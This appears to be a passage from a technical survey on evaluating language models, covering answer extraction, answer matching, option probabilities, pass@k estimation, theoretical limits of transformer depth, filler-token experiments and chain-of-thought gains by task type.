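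A model may also state several answers. In another reply in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, the model calls each of four statements about a cubic function the correct answer in turn. The right option is A, so a program that takes the first match marks the reply correct, while one that takes the last match records D and marks it wrong.

Molfese and colleagues tested whether extractors notice such problems by using Gemini 1.5 Flash to create 1,000 replies with contradictory reasoning and 1,000 with several answers. The 8B xFinder extractor flagged only 1.9% of the contradictory replies and 10.9% of those with several answers. Because the replies were artificial, these figures don't measure how often models produce such replies.

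A model's accuracy depends on whether refusals and other unusable replies count as wrong or are excluded. Suppose a model gives 760 right answers, 190 wrong answers and 50 unusable replies. Its accuracy is 76% if the unusable replies count as wrong, as they do in *PetriBench*, and 80% if they are excluded. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) uses GPT-4o-mini to extract answers, with regular expressions as a backup, and excludes refusals and empty replies. Excluding them made almost no difference, because only 71 of 102,048 responses were unusable. The choice matters more for a model like Llama 2 7B, which refused every "moral scenarios" question. It scores zero on that subject if refusals count as wrong and has no score if they are excluded.

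### How extraction errors change comparisons

Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly, but the extractor misses a tenth of the correct answers. The measured accuracy is $0.80 \times 0.90 = 0.72$, or 72%. More generally, if $t$ is the true accuracy, $m$ the share of right answers that the scoring misses and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts, then

$$\text{measured accuracy} = t(1-m) + (1-t)f$$

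Testing more questions doesn't remove this error. It only makes the tester more certain of the wrong figure.

The error matters most when $m$ differs between the things the tester is comparing. Suppose the same model gets 75% right when it answers with a single letter, and the extractor reads every letter correctly. Reasoning raises the model's true accuracy to 80%, but its measured accuracy falls to 72%, so the tester would conclude that reasoning lowers accuracy.

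Molfese and colleagues found a milder case of this, in which regular expressions failed to find an answer in 8.2% of the chains of thought, compared with 0.6% of replies in a fixed format. With regular expressions, the eight models' average accuracy on MMLU-Redux was 57.6% with a chain of thought and 57.7% with the fixed format, so reasoning seemed not to help. With xFinder, the scores were 60.3% and 58.0%. On science and maths subjects, the apparent gain from reasoning was 1.3 points with regular expressions and 3.6 with xFinder. The true gain is uncertain, because xFinder also made mistakes on the chains of thought and may have added some knowledge of its own.

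Extraction errors also affect larger and newer models. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026) tests models on linguistics puzzles and compares their answers with the key line by line, so one missing line can cause all the later answers to be marked wrong. Light clean-up of the output raised GLM-5.2's score from 30.5 to 45.0 and Claude Opus's from 61.0 to 75.1, but didn't change the scores of models that had followed the format. Thirty-three teams in the challenge tried chain-of-thought prompting, but it lowered scores on average and none of the top six kept it, partly because the extra text made answers harder to extract and partly because it took too long.

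### Matching free answers to a reference

The methods described so far are for answers that are an option letter or a number. If the model answers in its own words instead, the tester doesn't have to show it the options, which can give the answer away. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 83% on a two-option version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

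Answer matching gives the tested model only the question. A second model then receives the question, the free-form answer and the reference answer, and judges whether the two answers mean the same thing. This is usually easier than judging the answer without a reference, because the second model doesn't need to solve the problem.

To compare the methods, Chandak and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B solve the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers a program can check. They measured agreement with that program by Scott's π, another statistic that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect:

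| Way of scoring | Agreement |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, with the reference answer | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, with the reference answer | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3, without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Model judges each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Cloze scoring | 0.07 |

A 1.7-billion-parameter model given the reference answer agreed with the program better than a 671-billion-parameter model without it. With ordinary multiple choice, 85% of the errors were questions that Qwen2.5-7B got right with the options but wrong without them. Judging each option separately gave an accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but its agreement was low, so it often gave credit for different questions.

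No program can check most answers in MMLU-Pro or in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, so Chandak and colleagues graded 800 responses from four models by hand. Recent models given the reference answer to grade with agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. When models answered without seeing the options, scores on GPQA Diamond fell by over 20% and the ranking changed, with some of the open-weight models that had done well on multiple choice dropping several places.

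Answer matching only works if the question has one right answer and makes sense without its options. Filtering for such questions removed more than half of the questions in the two benchmarks, and science and maths made up a larger share of those that remained. Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether a model could raise its score by giving vague answers or listing several possibilities.

The matcher needs checking as well. In Jo and colleagues' tests on trivia questions, Qwen3-32B, using a standard grading prompt, rejected 43 of 51 answers that a person judged correct. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B accepted 64 of 70 wrong answers. The prompts and questions differed from Chandak and colleagues', so the two papers don't directly contradict each other, but one matching set-up working well doesn't guarantee that another will.

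### Reading option probabilities after reasoning

The tester can let the model write a chain of thought, add "Answer:", and then read the probability the model gives each option, as Jo and colleagues did on multiple-choice questions. This combines chain-of-thought generation with first-token scoring, so the model can still reason and the tester doesn't have to search its text for an answer.

One run gives the probability of an answer $a$ after one particular chain of thought $r$. The overall probability of $a$ on question $q$ is the average over all possible chains, as in the train example:

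$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_r P(r \mid q)\,P(a \mid q, r)$$

There are far too many possible chains to add up, so the tester samples $N$ of them, $r_1, \ldots, r_N$, and takes the mean:

$$\hat{P}(a \mid q) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P(a \mid q, r_i)$$

The estimate accounts for $P(r \mid q)$ because likely chains turn up more often in the sample. Suppose four chains lead to probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.02 and 0.97 for B. The estimate is their average, 0.74. A tester who sampled only one of these chains could have reported 99% confidence in B or 2%, depending on the chain.

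The sampling temperature, which controls how often unlikely tokens appear, affects which chains the model generates and therefore the estimate. After the added "Answer:", the model may also give a different option from the one it gave in its reasoning, which Jo and colleagues list among the weaknesses of their method.

Two studies examined these probabilities after reasoning. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three multiple-choice benchmarks. They let each model write up to 512 tokens of reasoning, added a final question about the options, and rescaled the option probabilities to sum to one. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on ARC Challenge, accuracy rose from 67.4% to 87.9%, and the entropy of the option probabilities fell by 93%, leaving nearly all the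 probability on one option.

The probabilities also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Their score on this measure fell from 0.78 to 0.70, where 0.5 is chance. Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern with Llama 3.1 8B, though the accuracies they report for it look oddly high. They report 91.6% on MMLU after reasoning, while *Mind the Gap* reports 70.1%. The scores before and after reasoning also cover different sets of mistakes, because reasoning corrected many of the original ones, and those that remain may be harder to detect.

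Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried to separate the influence of the reasoning text from that of the model reading it. They used ambiguous questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each answered by 100 people. They had seven reasoning models write chains of thought, then had each model read the chains from all seven before measuring the probabilities it gave to the answer options.

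On one of the three sets of questions, MNLI, differences between the chains explained 99.5% of the variation in accuracy, so it hardly mattered which model read a given chain. The reading model mattered more for the order of the less likely options. It explained 71.1% of the variation in how well that order matched the human answers, while the chains explained 13.1%. When Chen and colleagues cut the chains short, the chains explained 8.5% of the variation in accuracy after six tenths of the text and 65.2% after nine tenths. This sharp rise fits their observation that chains often finish by stating a conclusion, which the reading model can copy.

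This would also explain the very high probabilities in Cheng and colleagues' results. After "so the answer is B", a model should give B a probability near 1, whether or not the reasoning was sound. A high probability at that point mainly reflects the conclusion already written in the chain. The tester has to sample more chains to find out how reliably the model reaches that conclusion.

Chen and colleagues' findings on exact probabilities are less secure than those on accuracy and order, because they divided each option's raw logit by the sum of the logits instead of using softmax. Logits of 20, 18 and 16 then become 37%, 33% and 30%, whereas softmax gives 87%, 12% and 2%. Adding the same constant to all three logits would change the first set of percentages but not the softmax ones. Some of the differences they found between models' probability distributions may therefore reflect the overall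 size of each model's logits. Accuracy and order aren't affected, because dividing by a positive sum doesn't change how the options rank.

### Scoring several samples of the same question

A tester who samples $n$ replies to each question can score them in several ways. One is mean accuracy, which is $c/n$ averaged over all the questions, where $c$ is the number of correct replies to a question. It estimates how often a single reply is right.

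Majority vote, also known as self-consistency, takes the most common final answer across samples and scores only that one. The result depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. If a model gives the right answer, B, in four of ten samples, the vote picks B when the other six are split equally between A and C, but picks A when all six are A. Mean accuracy is 40% in both cases. As the number of samples grows, majority vote settles on the model's most likely answer, so compared with mean accuracy it raises the model's score on questions where that answer is right and lowers it on the others.

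Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ samples is correct. If each sample is independently correct with probability $p$, then pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. The tester doesn't know $p$, and putting $c/n$ in its place gives an estimate that is too low on average for $k$ above 1. The unbiased estimator, for $n \geq k$, is

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Here $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ of the $n$ samples, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ that are all wrong. The fraction is the share of groups of $k$ that contain no correct answer. Each group is a set of $k$ independent samples, so the estimate is right on average.

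With 100 samples, two of them correct, and $k = 10$:

$$1 - \frac{\binom{98}{10}}{\binom{100}{10}} = 1 - \frac{90 \times 89}{100 \times 99} \approx 0.19$$

Using $p = 0.02$ directly would give $1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 0.18$. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty from seeing only two successes. A 95% confidence interval for $p$ runs from about 0.2% to 7%, which corresponds to pass@10 values from about 2% to 52%. This uncertainty limits any claim about a single question, though a benchmark average over many questions can be much more precise.

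Pass@k measures whether a model can produce a correct answer, even if it rarely does, but not whether it can identify which of its answers is correct. One correct reply in ten helps a user only if they have some way to recognise it, such as running a generated program to see whether it works.

Pass@k is nearly useless for four-option questions, since guessing gives a pass@10 of $1 - 0.75^{10} \approx 0.94$. Even with ten options, guessing gives 0.65. Free-form answers avoid this problem but make grading errors more serious. A grader that wrongly accepts 1% of wrong answers adds at most one percentage point to mean accuracy. Over 100 wrong samples, though, it has a 63% chance of accepting at least one, provided its errors are independent. A grader may instead repeat the same error whenever the same wrong answer recurs, so the tester should read the few replies marked correct.

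Finding no correct answers doesn't show that the probability of one is zero. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of no successes in $n$ samples is $(1-p)^n$. The largest rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one that makes the chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 1,000 samples, the limit is about 0.3%. A model that answered correctly at that rate would have a 95% chance of producing at least one correct answer in 1,000 samples. The 0.3% figure applies only to the tester's prompt, temperature and token limit, and it assumes that the grader recognises every correct answer. If the grader misses a tenth of them, the limit rises to about 0.33%.

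## Why written reasoning can reach answers that one forward pass cannot

A single forward pass produces the probabilities for a one-letter answer, and sampling the answer a thousand times draws from those same probabilities each time. If the question needs more computation than one pass can do, more samples don't help.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. The designers choose the number of layers before training. Qwen3-235B, for example, has 94. Each layer computes a vector (a list of numbers) for every token, using the previous layer's vectors for that token and the tokens before it. In Qwen3-235B, a result can therefore feed into a further calculation only about 94 times before the model has to output a token. A longer prompt adds vectors to each layer but doesn't add layers. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes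 this as adding width without depth.

When the model generates a token, the software adds it to the input, and the next forward pass processes it from the bottom layer up. A result that took 94 layers to compute can then be the starting point for another 94. At each layer, later tokens can also use the vectors of earlier ones, but only those from the layer below, so a result from the top layer can return to the bottom only as a written token.

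### Following a ball through six swaps

Suppose five cups stand in a row, with a ball under the cup in position 2. Someone swaps the cups in positions 2 and 5, then 1 and 3, then 4 and 5, 1 and 4, 3 and 5, and finally 1 and 3 again. A model that writes out its reasoning can note where the ball is after each swap:

| Swap | Positions swapped | Ball's position afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 5 | 5 |
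| 2 | 1 and 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 and 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 and 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 and 5 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 and 3 | 3 |

Each position depends only on the previous position and one swap. Six hundred swaps would make the text longer, but no step would be harder.

A model that has to answer at once must work through all the swaps in one forward pass. If it handles one swap per layer, it can't handle more swaps than it has layers. It could handle more by merging swaps. With six swaps, the first round would compute, in parallel, the combined effect of swaps 1 and 2, of swaps 3 and 4, and of swaps 5 and 6. The first pair moves a ball from position 2 to 5, the second from 5 to 1, and the third from 1 to 3. Each merged result has to cover all five starting positions, because the ball's position at the start of each later pair hasn't been computed yet. Two more rounds combine the three results into one.

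Merging takes three rounds for six swaps and ten for a thousand. The number of rounds grows much more slowly than the number of swaps, but it still grows, while the model's number of layers is fixed.

### What researchers have proved

To make this precise, theorists compare transformers with Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple gates such as AND, OR and NOT. A circuit's depth is the longest path from its input to its output. Two classes of problem matter here, where $n$ is the length of the input:

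- $\mathsf{TC}^0$ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with a number of gates that grows no faster than a polynomial in $n$. A gate may take any number of inputs, and there are also majority gates, which output 1 if more than half their inputs are 1.
- $\mathsf{NC}^1$ contains the problems that circuits can solve when the depth may grow in proportion to $\log n$ but each gate takes at most two inputs.

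Every problem in $\mathsf{TC}^0$ is also in $\mathsf{NC}^1$. Most theorists believe the reverse is false, but nobody has proved it, so many results below assume $\mathsf{TC}^0 \neq \mathsf{NC}^1$.

According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), nearly all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside $\mathsf{TC}^0$. These results commonly assume log precision, which means that each number inside the network is stored in a number of bits proportional to $\log n$. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) found a tighter limit when the number of bits is constant. Such transformers can't even tell whether a long string of bits contains an odd number of ones.

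The cup puzzle is closely related to the standard $\mathsf{NC}^1$ problem of deciding whether a series of rearrangements returns all five objects to their starting positions. If $\mathsf{TC}^0 \neq \mathsf{NC}^1$, no log-precision transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve this problem at every length without a chain of thought. (Li and colleagues prove this for fixed-point numbers.) A network that could always find the ball could also solve this problem, because five copies run side by side, one for each starting position, would show whether every cup was back in place. With four cups or fewer, circuits of fixed depth can solve the puzzle.

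Feng, Zhang and colleagues prove similar limits for evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023). To avoid decimals, they use whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed prime, as hours do on a clock. Assuming $\mathsf{TC}^0 \neq \mathsf{NC}^1$ and log precision, they show that for any number of layers and any polynomial limit on the network's width, there is a problem size at which no such transformer can directly solve every problem of that size.

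A small transformer can solve arithmetic expressions of any length if it writes out the steps. Feng and colleagues construct one with five layers that carries out one operation at a time and copies the rest, as in $(3+4)\times 2 \to 7 \times 2 \to 14$. Four layers are enough for the equations. The "effective depth" of these networks grows with the number of tokens they write, so sizing them for longer problems doesn't require more width.

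How much a chain of thought adds depends on how its length grows with the input. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, give these results:

| Reasoning steps, for input length $n$ | Problems a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$ |
| Proportional to $\log n$ | Only problems solvable with memory proportional to $\log n$ |
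| Proportional to $n$ | All problems that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve in one reading of the input, and some others |
| Polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The cup puzzle belongs in the third row, since a machine with five states, one for each position of the ball, can solve it. The general result behind the table is that

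$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{SPACE}(t(n) + \log n)$$

where $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ is the set of problems that transformers can solve with $t(n)$ reasoning steps. The left side is the set a Turing machine (a standard mathematical model of a computer) can solve in time proportional to $t(n)$, and the right side is the set it can solve with memory proportional to $t(n) + \log n$. The limits on what transformers can do assume log precision. The proofs of what they *can* do also assume an idealised form of attention, in which each position averages equally over the positions it selects, and a slightly modified way of normalising the vectors between layers.

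Li and colleagues prove a similar result for circuits. With $T$ reasoning steps, a transformer of fixed depth and constant precision can solve any problem that a circuit with $T$ gates can. In their construction, each token records the output of one gate, which later gates can use as input. They also show why very short chains add little. A chain of $\log_2 n$ binary tokens has only $n$ possible versions, so a shallow circuit can check them all in parallel and keep the one the transformer would have written.

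### Worst cases and trained models

We can't infer from these theorems whether a particular model can follow six swaps in one pass, because the limits apply as $n$ grows, and a large enough network can solve any puzzle of a fixed length. A network also counts as failing if it gets a single input wrong, so a model could be right on 99% of inputs without contradicting the theorems. The positive results show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

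To address the second of these gaps, He and colleagues ask how often a fixed-depth computation can be right on average. They call the best possible accuracy the task's ceiling. Their main example uses the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. The task is to name the overall result of a random series of these rearrangements. For long enough series, the ceiling is one in 60, the same as guessing. This result again assumes that $\mathsf{TC}^0$ and $\mathsf{NC}^1$ are different.

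They then trained small transformers on the task. Models trained to write the running result after each element were correct at every length up to 128 elements. When the researchers replaced this chain of results with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing. Models trained without a chain could follow the running result for about 8 elements with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. These models tracked more elements than they had layers, which would be possible if they merged elements in parallel.

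Lack of feedback during training doesn't explain the limit. In experiments by He and colleagues, models without a chain were given the correct running result at every position as a training target. Li and colleagues did the same in an earlier experiment with rearrangements of five objects, and only models that wrote the intermediate results did well. Those without a chain mostly stayed near 20% accuracy, which is what guessing a number from one to five would achieve.

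Some of He and colleagues' other results are better explained by what the models learned than by lack of depth. On one group of rearrangements with a ceiling of 100%, models without a chain scored only 25% at 128 elements because they hadn't learned the solution in training. Models that wrote only every second running result, or fewer, did no better than guessing. A four-layer network that can follow 30 elements can easily combine two, so lack of depth can't be the reason.

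The same is true of a test on larger models. He and colleagues described the 60-way task in words, as an object being rotated, and gave it to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The prompt included a lookup table for every rotation. Without a chain of thought, no model scored above 3%, even with only four rotations. They did equally badly on two easier versions with a ceiling of 100%. Four lookups should fit in a network with dozens of layers, so these models had probably not learned to do them in one pass. With a chain of thought, Qwen3-32B scored 62% on four rotations and 29% on eight. If each rotation had the same chance of error, 62% on four would imply about 38% on eight, so errors seem to build up slightly faster than that.

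### Two facts in one pass

The same difficulty can affect factual questions. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) asked models questions such as which letter comes last in the name of the capital of Haryana, a state in India. This is a two-hop question because the model has to find the capital, Chandigarh, before it can find the last letter, "h". A model may answer each part correctly on its own and still get the combined question wrong when it answers directly. If it writes "Chandigarh" first, it only has to find the last letter.

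One explanation is that the model finds the intermediate fact too late. Biran and colleagues, cited by Brauer and colleagues, found that models tend to identify the intermediate fact in early layers and use it in later ones. Copying vectors from a late layer back into an earlier one, and letting the pass continue from there, corrected up to 66% of the answers the models had got wrong. This adds no knowledge but lets the model use some of its layers a second time.

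Researchers have reached different conclusions about how well models combine facts without writing out their reasoning. Yang and colleagues used prompts such as "the mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" and found that models identify the singer internally, but found weaker evidence that they then use this to identify his mother. Balesni and colleagues found that frontier models can combine several facts without a chain of thought.

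A correct answer doesn't always show that the model combined two facts, because it may have read a sentence that links the song directly to the singer's mother. Yang and colleagues later repeated their work with controls for such shortcuts. A wrong answer may only mean that the model doesn't know one of the facts, so the tester should ask about each fact separately and keep only the questions where the model gets both right. Without this check, if a model gets each fact right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, we would expect it to get 81% of the combined questions right even if it combined facts perfectly.

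Brauer and colleagues also looked inside models as they added two recalled numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. They used the logit lens, which turns a vector from any layer into token probabilities as if it came from the last layer. When DeepSeek V3 answered correctly, both numbers appeared in its vectors, followed by their sum. When it answered incorrectly, both numbers still appeared but the sum didn't. This suggests that the model often retrieved both numbers and then failed to add them, though these are averages over many questions, so it may have lacked one of the numbers in some cases.

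### Extra tokens without content

A chain of thought gives the model more tokens and also puts intermediate results in them. To separate the two effects, researchers replace the reasoning with filler, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 100. The filler is the same for every question, so it carries no information about the answer.

In theory, filler should help with some problems but not others. The model can process all the dots in parallel in one pass, which gives each layer more vectors to work with. But the dots don't carry any result back to the bottom layer, so they don't add depth. In the cup puzzle, the model could merge different pairs of swaps at different dots, but it would still need enough layers to combine the results.

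In 2022, Wei and colleagues had models write only dots before answering, using as many dots as the solution would have needed tokens. The models did no better than when they answered directly. Lanham and colleagues got the same result with commercial models in 2023. In 2024, Pfau and colleagues showed that small transformers could learn to use such filler tokens, but only with special training on tasks whose steps can run in parallel.

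In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reported a benefit from filler in models with no such training. He made them answer immediately, with or without filler between the question and the answer. On easy competition mathematics, filler raised the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from 45% to 51%. Repeating the question instead of adding filler also helped.

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, extended this to 13 models. They used artificial problems instead of competition mathematics, including calculations with five to seven nested operations (modelled on one of Greenblatt's tasks) and multiplication of two four-digit numbers. Each prompt contained ten solved examples, with filler in the examples whenever the question had it. All settings used the same 1,000 problems for each task. These are some of the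 results, with the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler:

| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% | 40.2% | 61.0% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | 13.4% | 42.2% | 39.2% |
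| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 100.0% |

Opus 4.5 gained more here than on Greenblatt's problems, while some other models gained nothing. Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest gain, rising from 61.7% to 91.7% on arithmetic. But Baherwani and colleagues warn that the replies they could use from it may be a biased sample, because its interface doesn't allow prefilling. The same warning applies to GPT-5.5.

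The choice of filler also matters. Filler lists of animals, fruits or colours reduced Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy on multiplication from about 90% to almost zero. Much of this drop was a format problem, because the model had switched from short answers to long outputs.

Brauer and colleagues tested DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two large models with public weights. On chains of simple equations, in which each value depends on the one before, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. On the letter questions, DeepSeek V3 rose from 61% to 70%. Filler placed before the question didn't help. This makes sense if the model uses the filler positions to work on the question, since at those positions it can't process text that comes later in the prompt.

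A more direct test used pairs of questions with the same arithmetic but a different intermediate value, and copied the stored vectors for the dots from one question into the other. This changed the answer 35% of the time. In 6% of cases, the model gave the answer to the question the vectors came from. The answer therefore depended partly on what the model had computed at the dots.

Filler doesn't add depth, so its gains on a chain of equations probably come from making the model more reliable at steps that already fit in one pass, which would be consistent with the theory. Brauer and colleagues found that the intermediate values appeared in the same order across layers with and without filler. With dots, the values were spread over more positions. When DeepSeek V3 wrote its reasoning, each value appeared shortly before the model wrote it down.

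Processing the question at the filler positions can't explain every gain, however. In one test, Baherwani and colleagues stopped those positions from using any earlier part of the prompt, so they couldn't have processed the question. The filler still improved Qwen3-235B's performance on multiplication.

In tests that compare the content of the reasoning with the extra tokens, the content matters far more. Experiments by He and colleagues let four open reasoning models, with up to 32 billion parameters, finish their chains on competition mathematics, then replaced the chains with filler. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, accuracy fell by 52 to 60 points. Scores differed by up to 11 points between ways of removing the chain, including leaving it empty, so a six-point gain from filler, like the one Greenblatt found, could be hidden in that range.

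In another test, shuffling the sentences of the chain changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, while shuffling the individual tokens reduced accuracy to what it was with an empty chain. Sentence order hardly mattered because the chain was already finished, and the model only had to find the sentence that stated the answer. The result doesn't mean the model could have written the sentences in any order.

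### Too few steps or a missing skill

A model that fails the cup puzzle under first-token scoring may be able to follow one swap but not six in a single forward pass.

The number of steps a model can do in one pass depends on the model and the task, so testers have to measure it and can't work it out from the number of layers. Four-layer networks trained for the task by He and colleagues followed about 30 elements, while Qwen3-32B failed with four elements. GPT-5.5 was almost perfect at arithmetic that Opus 4.5 got right less than half the time.

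Testers can distinguish a missing skill from too many steps by varying the number of steps while keeping each step the same. Suppose a model answering directly gets 99% of one-swap puzzles right but only 22% of eight-swap puzzles, where guessing gives 20%. If it scores 90% on the same eight-swap puzzles when it writes down each position, it can follow swaps, and it failed the direct test because the puzzles required too many swaps in one pass. If another model fails even one-swap puzzles when it can reason first, the tester has better grounds to suspect a missing skill, though that model may also have misunderstood the question.

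Filler tokens provide another check. A row of dots contains no information about the capital of Haryana, so if adding dots reliably raises a model's score on such questions to above chance, the model must already have stored some of the facts it seemed to lack.

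## How much accuracy reasoning adds, task by task

If written reasoning helps mainly by giving a model room for more steps, it should improve accuracy a lot on long calculations and little on questions the model can answer from memory. Most measurements fit this pattern. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), the original paper on the method, suggested that gains are largest when the task is hard and takes several steps, the model is large, and the accuracy of direct answers has improved little as models have grown.

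### BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro

In 2022, Suzgun and colleagues built BIG-Bench Hard from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. As *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) describes, they left out tasks that were awkward to grade, had too few examples or had no human scores. They also left out every task on which the best reported model beat the average human rater. On the 23 remaining tasks, models such as GPT-3 and PaLM did worse than the average rater when asked to answer directly.

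Tasks that models do poorly on when answering directly leave a lot of room for improvement, so gains on BIG-Bench Hard probably overstate what reasoning adds to a typical task. A high score on BIG-Bench Hard also doesn't always require much reasoning. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), which introduces a harder successor, notes that most of the older problems need only a few steps and some have shortcuts. For example, in a task about naming shapes from drawing commands, the answer is "triangle" whenever there are three "L" commands.

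MMLU and MMLU-Pro allow a comparison of the same models on two related exams. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-Pro*, removed 5,886 MMLU questions that most of a group of eight small models got right, added harder science and maths problems, and used GPT-4 Turbo to increase the options from four to as many as ten. They then tested several models with and without a chain of thought:

| Model | MMLU, direct | MMLU, reasoned | MMLU-Pro, direct | MMLU-Pro, reasoned |
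|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.2% | 88.7% | 53.5% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.7% | 86.5% | 48.4% | 63.7% |
| Phi-3 medium | 78.0% | 79.4% | 47.5% | 55.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.6% | 62.7% | 31.5% | 35.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 66.0% | 62.4% | 27.0% | 33.7% |

Chain-of-thought reasoning raised GPT-4o's score by 1.5 points on MMLU and 19.1 on MMLU-Pro. Lucky guesses are more common on MMLU, which has four options per question instead of ten, but correcting for them only changes the gains to about 2 and 21 points. GPT-4o also had little room to improve on MMLU, but that can't fully explain the difference, because Llama 3 8B had plenty of room there and its score fell. The main cause is probably that many more MMLU-Pro questions need a calculation.

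### Gains by kind of task

The broadest comparison from this period is by Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?* They searched 4,642 conference papers and found 110 that compared chain of thought with direct answers, yielding 1,218 comparisons. Chain of thought raised average scores by 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 on maths and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, the average score was 56.1 without it and 56.8 with it.

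Published comparisons may favour tasks where reasoning works, so Sprague and colleagues also ran their own tests, with 14 models and 20 datasets. These are the averages over the models:

| Kind of task | Direct | Reasoned | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 22.6% | 50.2% | 27.6 |
| Symbolic | 45.2% | 56.1% | 10.9 |
| Knowledge | 73.3% | 77.5% | 4.2 |
| Soft reasoning | 58.3% | 60.3% | 2.0 |
| Commonsense | 74.8% | 75.7% | 0.9 |

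"Soft reasoning" covers questions that take more than a simple inference but have no agreed formal method, such as who the culprit is in a short murder mystery.

Results for individual tasks and models can differ greatly from the averages. On a soft-reasoning task that involves assigning people to jobs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 63.2% to 80.4% while Phi-3 Small fell from 61.6% to 47.2%. The maths average includes GPQA, where every model scored between 18% and 28% with either method. Guessing would give 25%, so the GPQA results provide almost no information about reasoning but lower the average gain. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the largest gain for a single model was 66.9 points.

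Much of the gain on knowledge tests also came from maths. Sprague and colleagues divided the MMLU questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's output, and found that questions with one accounted for up to 95% of the total gain. An equals sign is a rough marker of calculation, and a tester can't fully sort the questions this way in advance because the sign may appear only in the model's output.

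Another of their experiments separated planning a solution from carrying it out. Models first turned each problem into a short program or a set of logical formulas, then either answered at once or worked through the plan in writing. For many models and datasets, most of the gain came from working through the steps rather than from having a plan. Passing the plan to a Python interpreter or a logic solver usually worked better still. A model with a low direct score on such problems may therefore be able to set them up correctly but unable to solve them without writing out the steps.

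### What newer models have changed

Those tests used models prompted to reason. Some later reasoning models gain a lot on factual questions too. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) turned thinking on and off in six models. One of their tests was FRAMES, whose questions require several facts. An example is who would have been prime minister when Princess Diana was ten if she had been born three years earlier. None of the models could look anything up.

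With reasoning, GPT-5's accuracy on FRAMES rose from 14.6% to 64.9%, GPT-5 mini's from 22.0% to 47.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4's only from 50.4% to 52.8%. Some models also became more accurate on questions about a single fact.

Part of GPT-5's 50-point gain came from answering more often. It was prompted to answer only if it was sure, and with minimal thinking it declined 75% of the questions. Among the questions it answered, accuracy rose from 58% to 81%, but these figures aren't directly comparable because the few questions it answered with minimal thinking were presumably the easiest for it. GPT-5 mini's gain is harder to explain this way, because its prompt didn't include an instruction to decline when unsure, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 26% to 60%.

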